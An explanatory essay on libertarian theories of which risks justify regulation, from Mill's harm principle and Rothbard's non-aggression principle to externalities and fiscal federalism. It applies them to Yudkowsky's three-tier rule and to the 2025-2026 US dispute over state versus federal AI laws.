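# Libertarian arguments about which harms justify collective regulation: risks to customers, to bystanders and to people in other countries

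## What the rule says and the ideas it uses

Libertarianism is a family of political views that prize individual freedom and permit force against a person only within narrow limits, chiefly to stop that person from violating others' rights. Libertarians must therefore decide which dangers count as violations and which are a person's own business. The three-tier rule sorts dangers by who bears them. If a product endangers only customers who knowingly accept the danger, the matter is between them and the seller, so an adult may buy a fast motorcycle and ride it without a helmet. If it endangers people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country may regulate it. If it endangers people in other countries, as the aerosol propellants that thinned the ozone layer did, governments should settle the matter by treaty.

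The rule in this form comes from *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning about advanced AI. He applies the hands-off answer only to customers who know what they are getting into, and even then only as a strong default. He thinks local rules make sense for bystanders partly because places can try different laws and people can choose where to live. His example for the third tier is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, which he thinks would be liable to kill everyone wherever it was built.

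The rule covers two questions. The first is whether anyone may use force at all, and that depends on consent. The second is which authority may use it, and that depends on how far the harm spreads. Most of the long literature on the first question goes back to a short book by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill.

### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the only purpose for which others may rightfully use power over an adult against his will is "to prevent harm to others". Philosophers call this the harm principle. By power Mill meant the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties. He thought a man's own good, physical or moral, was a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him. Mill applied the principle only to adults in possession of their faculties, and he excluded societies he considered "backward", where he was prepared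 to accept despotism.

The principle separates acts that concern only the person who does them from acts that harm others. Consent can move an act from the second group to the first, because Mill's private sphere also includes conduct that affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". A punch in the street is an assault, while the same punch in a boxing ring is part of a sport both fighters have chosen. But a boxer who fights because someone has threatened his family has not consented freely, and one whose opponent has hidden metal in his glove has been deceived about what he agreed to.

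Mill anticipated the objection that nobody lives alone. A man who drinks away his wages hurts his family and perhaps sets a bad example to his neighbours. Mill granted most of this, but he allowed society to intervene only when someone does definite injury to particular people or breaches a particular duty. If drink leaves a man unable to pay his creditors, the law may punish him for failing to pay them, but not for drinking. Mill thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, but that no one should be punished simply for being drunk. When conduct breaks no duty and injures no identifiable person, he thought society could bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom. He placed outside the private sphere any conduct that involves "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", so his rule covered risk from the beginning, although he gave no measure of how large or how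 certain the risk had to be.

Mill discussed risks that people run themselves. Suppose a man is about to step onto a bridge that officials have found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous and might hold, Mill thought bystanders should warn him and let him cross, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

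Mill allows more regulation of selling than the first tier of the three-tier rule does. He called trade "a social act", which in principle brings it within society's jurisdiction, and he defended free trade on the separate ground that competition supplies cheap and good products. He had no doubt that the state was entitled to police adulterated food and dangerous workplaces, and he treated whether it should as a practical question. He objected to stopping people from getting a product at all, because that wrongs the buyer. In his example of poison, the law may require a label that states the danger, since no buyer can wish to remain ignorant of it. Because poison is also useful to murderers, the law may require the seller to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the purpose. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would go too far, because it would make poison expensive for everyone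 and sometimes impossible to obtain.

Distance comes up only in passing, in Mill's remarks on the Mormons, who had settled in a remote part of North America and practised polygamy. Mill disliked the practice intensely but denied that outsiders could rightly suppress it by force, provided that the Mormons committed no aggression against other nations and let anyone leave who wished to. The freedom to leave also matters in Yudkowsky's second tier, where differing local laws are tolerable because people can move. But moving does not protect people from a harm that reaches every place they might go.

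### Which side effects count as wrongs

Economists use the word externality for a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. Factory smoke that settles on a neighbour's washing is a negative externality, and the protection that one person's vaccination gives the neighbours is a positive one. The harms in the second and third tiers are all externalities, but those in the first tier are not, because the person who bears them is a party to the deal.

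But libertarians do not regard every negative externality as a wrong. If a new bakery opens across the road from an old one and sells bread for less, the old baker may lose his living without having agreed to any of it. Economists call such losses "pecuniary" externalities because they arrive through prices rather than through smoke, noise or contaminated water. Mill treated them as a standard exception. He observed that whoever wins a competitive examination or succeeds in a crowded profession gains from the disappointment of others, but society recognises no right to be spared it and should step in only against fraud, treachery or force. This is why he insisted that harm to others is necessary to justify interference but not always sufficient.

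Libertarians who argue from property reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. The newcomer has not touched the old baker's oven or flour, which were his property. The old baker never owned his customers' future purchases, because they were free to buy wherever they liked. By the same reasoning, a translator who loses her clients to a cheap AI program has not been wronged, however heavy her loss, but a person physically injured by the program may well have been wronged.

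### Self-ownership, natural rights and non-aggression

That property argument needs an account of what people own, and many libertarians begin with the body. Self-ownership is the idea that people have the same kind of control over themselves that an owner has over a possession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* divides this control into several rights. A self-owner may decide how others use her body and may transfer that right to them, but she cannot lose it without her consent. She can claim compensation if someone uses her body without permission, and can restrain a person who is about to do so. Self-ownership explains why consent matters so much, because an assault and a boxing match may involve identical blows and differ only in whether the person hit gave permission.

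Self-ownership is usually presented as a natural right, meaning a right over one's body and property that people have independently of any government. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known modern statement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that such rights do not come from a social contract and bind governments as much as individuals. They are also negative, meaning that they forbid certain acts against a person but do not oblige anyone to help. Mill, by contrast, thought society could sometimes compel a man to testify in court or to save a life. Natural rights also hold even when violating them would do more good than harm overall. Nozick's reason was that people are separate, with one life each, and no social being suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. Forcing one person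 to sacrifice for another's benefit therefore simply uses the first.

The non-aggression principle turns these rights into a rule about force. The economist Murray Rothbard set it out in *Property and Exchange*, a chapter of *For a New Liberty* (1973, revised 1978). No one may aggress against the person or property of anyone else, where aggression means "the initiation of the use or threat of physical violence". Force in reply to aggression is allowed. The *Bet On It Book Club*, an online reading of the chapter, compares the principle to a rule children learn early, that whoever punches first is in the wrong. Unusually, Rothbard applied it to governments as strictly as to anyone else. A private gang that took a share of everyone's income would be committing robbery, so he called taxation robbery too, and conscription slavery.

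Mill would have accepted many of these conclusions about personal freedom but not their foundation. He expressly gave up any advantage from "abstract right" and based his whole case on utility, in the broad sense of people's lasting interests. Rothbard thought utility an unsafe foundation, and in his chapter he tested it on an invented society that believes all redheads are agents of the Devil. There are very few redheads, and everyone else takes great satisfaction in executing them. Rothbard argued that a libertarian who adds up consequences might have to approve of the executions, while one who believes in natural rights would call them murder whatever the benefits. The example is a caricature, and Mill's appeal to permanent interests was meant to rule out that kind of calculation. But utilitarians are still willing in principle to weigh a harm against a benefit, while believers in natural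 rights think some harms should not be weighed at all.

### Three families of libertarian

Natural-rights anarchists, whose leading figure is Rothbard, hold that the non-aggression principle rules out the state altogether. Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, retells the argument as Roy Childs put it to Ayn Rand in 1969. Suppose a citizen sets up a protection service in competition with the government. If the government shuts the service down by force, it has started the violence and is unjust. If it leaves the service alone, it has given up its monopoly and is no longer a state. These anarchists expect competing firms to sell policing and courts instead. They can accept that a bystander has a right not to be poisoned, but they cannot give a city government the job of protecting that right.

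Minimal-state libertarians think a very small government can pass the test. Nozick took up the problem after a long conversation with Rothbard, and in his book he tries to show how a state could grow out of private protection agencies without violating anyone's rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes the result as a "nightwatchman" state. It may tax people to pay for police, courts and an army, but not for welfare or schooling. It also may not protect people from themselves, so it could not require motorcycle helmets.

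Classical liberals also favour a small state, but they accept a somewhat longer list of state tasks, such as defence and pollution control. The economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek are the usual examples. Neither favoured natural-rights theory. Hayek argued that information about needs and costs is scattered among millions of people, that a market lets each of them act on a piece of it, and that no central planner could collect it all. He accepted that a state may make people pay for basic policing, which a strict believer in self-ownership has trouble justifying. Friedman accepted government action on "neighborhood effects", his term for externalities. Rothbard listed this among the exceptions that he thought undermined Friedman's commitment to freedom. Mill belongs with this group in his method, though not in every conclusion.

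### Why risk is hard for all of them

A punch is a violation on any of these views, but a chance of injury is much harder to classify, because much of ordinary life involves imposing small risks on other people. Suppose each car journey carries a one-in-a-million chance of injuring a pedestrian. No single journey looks like an assault, but over a million journeys the expected number of injuries is one, and if the chances are independent, there is about a 63 percent probability that at least one person gets hurt.

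Believers in natural rights have no simple rule for which risks violate rights. If imposing any risk without consent violates a right, nobody may drive, since no driver can get permission from everyone he might hit. If only the injury violates a right, a man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done nothing that others may forbid if the gun doesn't fire. Nozick, quoted by Warren, admitted that "Actions that risk crossing another's boundary pose serious problems for a natural-rights position". He proposed to let people ban some risky acts if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. Rothbard replied that once fear of another person's risky activities can justify force, there is virtually no limit to the force it will justify.

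Warren sides mostly with Rothbard and would keep the line at aggressive action. An armed robber trying to get into a house has crossed that line, but known robbers meeting for pizza have not. He admits in a footnote that this standard does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, which is a large concession for anyone interested in new technology.

Pollution raises the same problem even when contact is certain. If people fully own themselves, a speck of soot that lands on an unwilling person seems to be a trespass, and banning every such speck would stop most human activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Mack answers that a sensible theory gives people some "elbow room" by loosening their protection against trivial intrusions so that everyone has more freedom to act. This is probably the natural way to fix the theory,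 but someone must then decide which intrusions are trivial, and the principle of self-ownership does not specify a threshold.

Risk is easier for classical liberals to deal with at first, because they never promised an absolute boundary and can weigh the chance of harm against the value of the activity. But they need good estimates of both, and Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered among many people gives them a reason to doubt that officials will have them. Mill had a related worry. He accepted that a government may act to prevent crimes and accidents, but he thought this power was far more open to abuse than the power to punish afterwards, because almost any freedom can fairly be said to make some offence easier to commit.

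Very large harms raise a different problem for the theory. Warren imagines a Professor Evil who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, and notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether rights give way in such a case. Nozick asked whether one may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

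## Matching the authority to how far the harm spreads

Yudkowsky starts from catastrophe, which Nozick hoped to leave aside. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he argues that the builders of superintelligence might not get the repeated tries that engineers usually need to make a new design work, and he asks what could stop anyone from building it. The three tiers take up only three short paragraphs. He presents them as his general political philosophy, with little separate defence, and uses them to explain why local action against superintelligence would fail.

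### From cigarette smoke to superintelligence

Yudkowsky favors a hands-off approach to risks borne by "voluntary customers who know what they're getting into", but only "by strong default". This does not protect a seller who hides a danger or whose customers had no real choice. A strong enough reason can also override the default, though he does not say how strong it must be.

Cigarette smoke fits the second tier, which he calls "a regional matter", because it affects people in the same room but seldom drifts across a border. One city can ban smoking in bars while the next allows it, and neither policy will much affect the other city's residents.

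Yudkowsky considers superintelligence "a matter for international negotiations and treaties" because a ban in one place would not protect even the people who live there. If datacentres for advanced AI were legal only in Iceland, he thinks companies could still build superintelligence there, and it could then kill people in all the countries that had outlawed it. He said much the same when the backers of a proposed national ban on new datacentres asked for his opinion. They later added a ban on exporting the relevant chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his answer may have influenced them. He proposes gathering the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision.

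This argument depends on whether partial regulation helps, as well as on how far the harm spreads. Carbon dioxide also crosses every border, but Yudkowsky grants that people who stop one coal-fired power station have achieved something, because the world ends up a little cooler. He thinks that if governments shut down 5 percent of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good because it depends on the weakest contributor, just as protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch of a dike. Someone who expects AI to cause many separate harms of moderate size, such as frauds and break-ins, could accept all three tiers and still think a national law worth having.

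Yudkowsky acknowledges that a ban is force. As a boy he read the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, and drew the libertarian lesson that government is violence. He now thinks the lesson leaves out a difference that matters to most people. In a well-run state, a person who pays his taxes knows that nobody will shoot him over them. Lawful force comes from a short list of sources whose rules an ordinary person can learn, and Yudkowsky wants it to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He admits that such force can still be unjust, as when a lord takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest.

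Private violence lacks this predictability, and Yudkowsky also thinks it could not work. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he runs, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy its chips. He therefore rejects the idea that anyone who truly believed in the danger would turn to violence. A parent may be certain that a child has cancer, he writes, but killing puppies will not cure it. He thinks only a rule that applies everywhere could work, and that only states can supply one. He would have them back it with military force if diplomacy failed, which carries its own dangers.

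A commenter on the essay accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but disputes that states are always the predictable party. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, it based its claim to legitimacy on rules that the king was breaking, and many governments use force capriciously. This is a fair objection to equating "lawful" with "by the state". But it does not justify the lone attacker, because companies can replace an executive whether or not the government is legitimate.

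### The economists' version

The idea that government should deal with harms that spread is much older than the worry about AI, and some of the best-known defenders of free markets held it. Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) attacks central planning but allows for pollution control. Hayek argued that private property guides people well only if owners gain from all the useful services their property provides and suffer for all the damage it does to others. Owners cannot confine the effects of deforestation, some farming methods, or factory smoke and noise to themselves and to neighbours who have agreed to put up with them for a price, so he accepted direct regulation in such cases. He also thought a ban on certain poisonous substances was compatible with competition, provided that it applied equally to all producers and was worth its cost.

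Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, gave a more exact test. A "neighborhood effect" occurs when one person's action affects others and it is not feasible to charge or compensate them. A man who pollutes a stream in effect forces people downstream to exchange good water for bad. They might have agreed to that at some price, but individually they can neither refuse the exchange nor collect the price. Friedman used parks to show how narrow the test is, concluding that neighborhood effects can justify a public city park but not a national one. Charging everyone who enjoys a city park would be very expensive, because they include passers-by and people whose windows overlook it. Yellowstone has few entrances and most visitors stay for some time, so a private owner could charge at the gate.

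Friedman also warned that people had used this reasoning to defend "almost every conceivable intervention". If a factory owner can't easily measure the harm he does to strangers, neither can an official, and a badly aimed rule will itself harm people without compensating them. Friedman wanted governments to draw up a balance sheet for each proposal and always count the threat to freedom against it, with more weight the larger the government already is. The economist Pierre Lemieux explains the extra weight with an example in Econlib's *Government Externalities and the Friedman Criterion*. A state that already watches people closely can more easily use a new law on morals to harass an unpopular minority. Lemieux doubts that any new intervention today would pass the test unless it replaced an existing one. Friedman didn't go that far, because he thought each case had to be decided on its facts.

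Friedman thought government power was "better in the county than in the state", and better in the state than in Washington, because a person who dislikes what his town does about sewage or schools can move to another town. Few people will, but he thought the possibility restrained officials. Someone who dislikes a national law has few places to go, and under a worldwide rule there would be none. Each move to a higher level of authority, which Yudkowsky recommends for far-reaching harms, therefore also weakens the check that Friedman relied on.

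In 1956 the American economist Charles Tiebout built a model based on the threat of moving. He imagined many towns, each with its own mix of taxes and services, and households that know what every town offers and can move freely. Households would sort themselves into the towns that suited them, so choosing a town would work for public services roughly as shopping does for ordinary goods. To get this result, Tiebout had to assume that nothing one town does affects another. The case for leaving a matter to local choice stops about where that assumption fails. If smoke blows in from the next valley, a family that has moved to a smoke-free town will still breathe it.

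Mancur Olson gave a rule for what to do beyond that point. Under his principle of "fiscal equivalence" (1969), the people who benefit from a public service should be the same people who pay for it through their government. If the government's territory is too small, outsiders benefit without paying, and the government will provide too little of the service. If the territory is too large, it includes taxpayers who gain nothing, and they may vote down a project that is well worth its cost to one region. By the same reasoning, a government whose territory is too small for the problem will allow too much harm. The principle is hard to apply in full because a river, a smoke plume and an airport's noise all cover different areas, and a separate government for each would require citizens to vote in many elections.

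Wallace Oates made the case for local control in his decentralisation theorem (1972). The theorem assumes that a central government would set one standard of service for everybody, that it can't provide the service more cheaply than local governments can, and that no effects spill over between places. Under those assumptions, local governments that each choose the best standard for their own residents will do at least as well as any uniform standard, and better wherever tastes or conditions differ. This is because each place could still choose the uniform standard if that were best for it. The result depends heavily on the assumption of uniformity, since a central government could in principle set different standards in different places. But the theorem supports Friedman's view that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes to move a decision to a higher level of government.

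### A plant on a river

An invented case shows how the answer can change with the level of government. A chemical plant brings its town benefits worth 10 and does 3 worth of damage there. The waste it discharges into a river does 12 worth of damage to a town downstream. In the last column of the table, the downstream damage is only 5 and the other numbers stay the same.

| Who decides | Downstream damage of 12 | Downstream damage of 5 |
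|---|---|---|
| The plant's town | 10 − 3 = +7, allow | 10 − 3 = +7, allow |
| The downstream town | −12, forbid | −5, forbid |
| A river authority covering both | 10 − 3 − 12 = −5, forbid | 10 − 3 − 5 = +2, allow |
| The national government | −5, forbid | +2, allow |

The plant's town gets the first case wrong because 12 of the damage falls on people who don't vote there, and the downstream town gets the second wrong because it counts none of the benefits. Only an authority that covers both towns has a reason to count everything. A national government reaches the same totals if nobody else is affected, but it brings in politicians from elsewhere who know little about the river and may trade their votes on it for something they care about more. A treaty would add foreign governments with no stake in the river.

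The two towns might also settle this between themselves. In the first case, the downstream town could pay the plant's town 9 to close the plant. The plant's town would give up a net 7 and receive 9, while the downstream town would avoid damage of 12, so both would be better off. Friedman argued in his stream example that thousands of separate residents can't easily strike such a deal, though two town councils perhaps can. But the victims would have to pay for clean water that many libertarians would say was already theirs.

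They would have a similar objection to the last column. A surplus of 2 justifies the plant only for someone willing to weigh one town's gain against another's loss, as Mill was and Rothbard was not. If the plant's town paid the downstream residents 5 and they all accepted, it would still keep 2 and nobody would have a complaint. If it doesn't pay, the river authority has authorised the harm without the consent of the people who bear it. Matching the authority to the reach of the harm ensures that someone takes the victims' losses into account, but it doesn't ensure the victims' consent.

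### How many people must agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to put a price on agreement in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, concerns a person choosing the voting rules for a group before knowing which side of later votes he will be on. Let N be the size of the group and k the number of members who must agree before it acts. The chooser expects two kinds of cost:

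- E(k), the external costs, is what he expects to lose through other people's decisions. It falls as k rises, and reaches zero when everyone must agree, because he can then veto anything that would hurt him.
- D(k), the decision costs, is the time and bargaining that agreement takes. It rises with k, and rises steeply as k approaches N.

He should choose the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k). At that point, requiring one more person's agreement would reduce external costs by about as much as it would increase bargaining costs.

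Suppose a resident of a town of 100 faces external costs of 30 and decision costs of 10 under a rule requiring 51 votes. With 70 votes the figures are 16 and 15, and with all 100 votes they are 0 and 90. The totals are 40, 31 and 90, so 70 votes is the best of the three rules for him. He must then compare that total with the cost of leaving the matter to private choice. If private choice would cost him 25, none of the three rules is worth having. If it would cost him 60, he should accept either 51 or 70 votes but would still prefer private choice to a rule of unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a bare majority. They expected people to want something close to unanimity where a vote could take away their property, and a looser rule for matters such as fire hazards and mosquitoes.

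Decision costs rise so steeply near unanimity because of holdouts. When 70 of 100 people must agree and one of them demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. When all 100 must agree, everyone's consent is essential, so each person can try to extract the whole gain from the deal. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that the cost of unanimous agreement also grows with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate.

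A worldwide group is therefore about the hardest case. A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, so among the 193 members of the United Nations, a ban that must hold everywhere starts with k equal to N. Each government can hold out for money or for concessions on an unrelated dispute. A few powerful states could lower k by agreeing among themselves and imposing the rule on the rest. That would reduce the bargaining but bring back the external costs for everyone in the excluded countries. Even if every government agreed, individuals could still bear external costs, since a government may sign a treaty that harms many of its own people.

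A worldwide ban could still be justified. Almost any rule that states could agree on would do less harm than extinction, though if the chance of extinction is tiny, the bargaining and the loss of freedom may well do more harm than the ban prevents. We can't use the formula to decide which estimate of that chance is right. Buchanan and Tullock also assumed that people are unsure which side they will be on in later votes, and they thought their analysis had little relevance where a dominant group can foresee its own permanent advantage. That assumption may not hold in world politics, because a state with many advanced chips and a state with none already know a good deal about how a ban would affect them.

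### When the rules spill over too

A regulation's effects can cross a border, as the plant's waste did. A company that trains one AI model for the whole United States can't easily train a second for a single state. If one large state requires safety tests before release, the company will probably run them for everybody. Customers elsewhere will then share the delay and expense, and perhaps the added safety, under a law they had no vote on. The state's legislators have little reason to count either effect. The strict state is then like the downstream town in the river example, forbidding things without counting what others would gain from them.

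California adopted such a law in September 2025, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Utah nearly adopted one too. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that covered developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state senate.

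The wider dispute concerns pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. The technology industry wants one national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The industry has had little success in Congress so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

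President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His group says the same of the commission. Colorado, which faced suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled.

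The main bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure with audits and transparency reports for leading developers. The act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

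The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Congress had passed neither version by the start of December.

The two versions deal with opposite kinds of spillover. Trahan's new one sets a floor, so no state could leave a developer almost unregulated and expose its neighbours to the risk, but a strict state could still impose the costs of its rules on everyone else. The July version would prevent that in the three areas it covers, but if the federal standard there turned out to be too weak, no state could make up for it. Oates's theorem gives some reason to prefer the floor, because states could keep trying different rules. However, a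 developer with one model for all fifty states may end up following the strictest rules.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate in Washington on 1 December, where some participants wanted to divide regulation between the states and the federal government by how far each harm spreads. Fiefia wanted the states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" and objected that three years is a very long time in AI. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, replied that the states' experiments can contradict one another, as when laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the data they may collect to do it. Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections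 and match them nationally.

The state governors had taken a position close to Fiefia's a week earlier. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, they want Washington to oversee national and international risks and the states to govern AI's use in areas they already regulate. This is close to the three-tier rule, with Washington in place of the treaty. That makes sense for a danger that stays inside the United States, but for superintelligence, Congress would still have no jurisdiction over Yudkowsky's Icelandic datacentre.

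## The strict view that only overt aggression may be stopped

Rothbard would have opposed a state AI law, a federal one or a treaty because he thought nobody may use force against people who have not attacked anyone. He therefore needed no rule for choosing the right level of government. *The Right to Self-Defense*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), allows force only against an actual invasion of someone's body or property, or against a threat of one that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". The person making the threat must have begun to act on it. A mugger who points a gun and demands a wallet has done so even if he never fires, but a man who scowls from across the street has not, and anyone who shoots him out of fear commits a crime. Rothbard counted fraud as an invasion too, because a seller who takes $1,000 for one car and delivers an older, worse one has in effect stolen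 the money.

Rothbard would allow force only against overt aggression because he thought a looser rule would let the state restrict people over remote risks of crime. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s argued that drink made crime more likely, so a ban on alcohol defended future victims. Rothbard replied that the same reasoning could justify making everyone take vitamins, since people short of vitamins might become irritable and irritable people might commit more crimes. In unclear cases, he wanted people left free, with the burden of proof on whoever uses force. He also thought police officers who rough up a suspect should stand trial for assault if the suspect turns out to be innocent. An official who closed a laboratory over an imaginary danger would presumably have to stand trial too.

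One objection is that people who must wait for an overt act may wait too long. Gordon (2014), who sides with Rothbard in *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War*, reports that the legal scholar Richard Epstein made this complaint about libertarian foreign policy, warning that by the time a threat is direct "it may be too late". Rothbard addressed the objection in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), arguing that a law permitting earlier action would only shift the danger, making people safer from attackers but less safe from frightened neighbours who strike first.

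This is a good answer for the scowling man, where either mistake leads to about one death, but it is much less convincing when one mistake closes a business and the other kills a million people. Rothbard ruled out that comparison by claiming that risk is subjective, so nobody can measure different people's risks and add them up. This is probably the weakest part of his case, since insurers routinely add up risks. He approved of insurance, but only as a way for people to pool their risks voluntarily.

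### Proof, causes and the polluter who was there first

In *For a New Liberty*, Rothbard called air pollution that injures others "aggression pure and simple", and he compared the complaint that a ban would raise costs to the complaint that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive. His 1982 paper kept the principle but set severe requirements for what a victim would have to show in court.

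Rothbard was lenient towards people who only risk harming others, but he was stricter than ordinary law towards people who actually cause harm. He favoured strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one causes even if one was careful. In an 1896 case, a shopkeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him, and an appeals court thought the mistake might excuse the shopkeeper if it was reasonable. Rothbard would have made him pay regardless, because the policeman had not attacked him.

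The victim must also prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that this defendant caused this injury. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false. Rothbard thought that was barely better than chance, and he would not accept statistics as a substitute for a causal chain. Suppose a town has 100 cases of lung disease a year, and 150 after a factory opens. If nothing else has changed, the factory is almost certainly making people ill. But if the patients are otherwise alike, each has only a one-in-three chance of being among the extra 50, so none of them could win. When a writer on pollution law complained that victims could almost never prove which emitter had harmed them, Rothbard answered that if so, "we must assent uncomplainingly".

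Rothbard thought some polluters had a complete defence because they were there first. He held that people come to own unused land by using it, and he extended this to noise and smoke. If an airport opens among empty fields, it acquires a right to keep making the same amount of noise. People who later build houses nearby have no complaint unless the airport gets louder, while a new airport beside existing houses is liable for all of its noise. He praised a New York court that in 1932 refused to shut down a coke oven for a woman who had moved in across the street, since she, like Yudkowsky's willing customers, had known what she was accepting.

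Under the strict view, smoke that people can see or smell is an invasion even without proof of harm, but gases, radio waves and radiation that nobody can sense are wrongs only when someone proves they cause harm. Everyone gives off a little radiation, so a ban on all of it would make everyone an offender.

Rothbard concluded that every safety regulation is illegitimate. In his view, a builder should pay if his building collapses, but a builder whose houses stand has wronged nobody, and an inspector who burdens him is the one committing aggression. For car exhaust, he proposed private ownership of roads instead of regulation. Neighbours could then sue a road's owner over the exhaust, which would give the owner a reason to set emission limits for the cars he let in.

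But this only works where one owner stands between the polluters and their victims. Bryan Caplan points out in the *Bet On It Book Club* that if a million people pollute at once, no victim can show that any one of them caused his injury, so all of them can keep polluting. Caplan thinks the 1982 rules therefore undo Rothbard's ban in practice. He seems to be right, at least for pollutants that mix in the air over a whole city or the planet.

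### Weapons that cannot be aimed

Rothbard was far less tolerant of nuclear weapons. *War, Peace, and the State* (Rothbard, 1963) argues that an archer or a rifleman can choose to hit only the criminal, while a nuclear bomb kills whoever lives nearby. He concluded that using such a bomb, or threatening to use it, could never be justified, and that the weapons' very existence "must be condemned". He called nuclear disarmament the highest political good of the age, and mass murder that threatens human survival the worst crime. He rejected the state power on which governments' later treaties to limit nuclear weapons rest, but he shared their aim.

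Rothbard's objection to nuclear missiles is surprising given his vitamin argument, because a missile in its silo has not hurt anyone. He did not ask how likely its owner was to launch it. He thought it was enough that nobody could use it without killing innocent people.

The economist Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, and Matthew Block turned this idea into a general rule in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* (Block and Block, 2000). They start from the view that merely owning a weapon is not aggression, since a pistol locked in a drawer threatens nobody. Their test is whether the owner could confine the weapon's harm to the people attacking him, which is possible with a bazooka but not with a hydrogen bomb in a city.

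Block and Block argue that whether the law may ban a weapon depends on how crowded its surroundings are. If 1,000 people lived evenly spread over Jupiter, each could keep an atomic bomb in the basement, because the blast and fallout would reach only the owner or his attacker. In a world as crowded as a packed phone booth, even a pistol would hit bystanders, and the law could ban it. They draw this as a downward-sloping curve, on which the most powerful weapon a person may own gets weaker as population density rises. They doubt that one could put numbers on both power and density, but if one could, the limit would be where the two multiplied together reach a fixed amount, so doubling the density would halve the permitted power. They would allow a ban on a "doomsday" bomb able to kill everyone on Earth, because it would exceed the limit anywhere on the planet.

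The strict school also distinguishes local harm from harm that spills over. Yudkowsky uses a harm's reach to decide whether a city, a country or a treaty should regulate it. Block and Block use reach to decide whether anyone may own the thing that could cause the harm, and they leave open who would enforce that decision.

Block and Block apply the rule only to weapons. An exploding nuclear power station would also harm people far away, but they consider nuclear power legitimate because a power station is not a weapon. They accept aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses for the same reason. Aircraft sometimes crash on people who never agreed to the risk, but they think no reasonable person would call an airliner a weapon. They also argue that if the test were the worst possible accident, we would have to ban open-air baseball stadiums, since a home run can break a window.

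It is hard to see why calling something a weapon should matter so much to the people it might kill. A better reason to distinguish bombs from reactors might be that a bomb kills when it works as designed, while a reactor kills only when something goes wrong. But then it matters how often things go wrong, because people living near a reactor that exploded every few years would have little reason to care that it was not a weapon.

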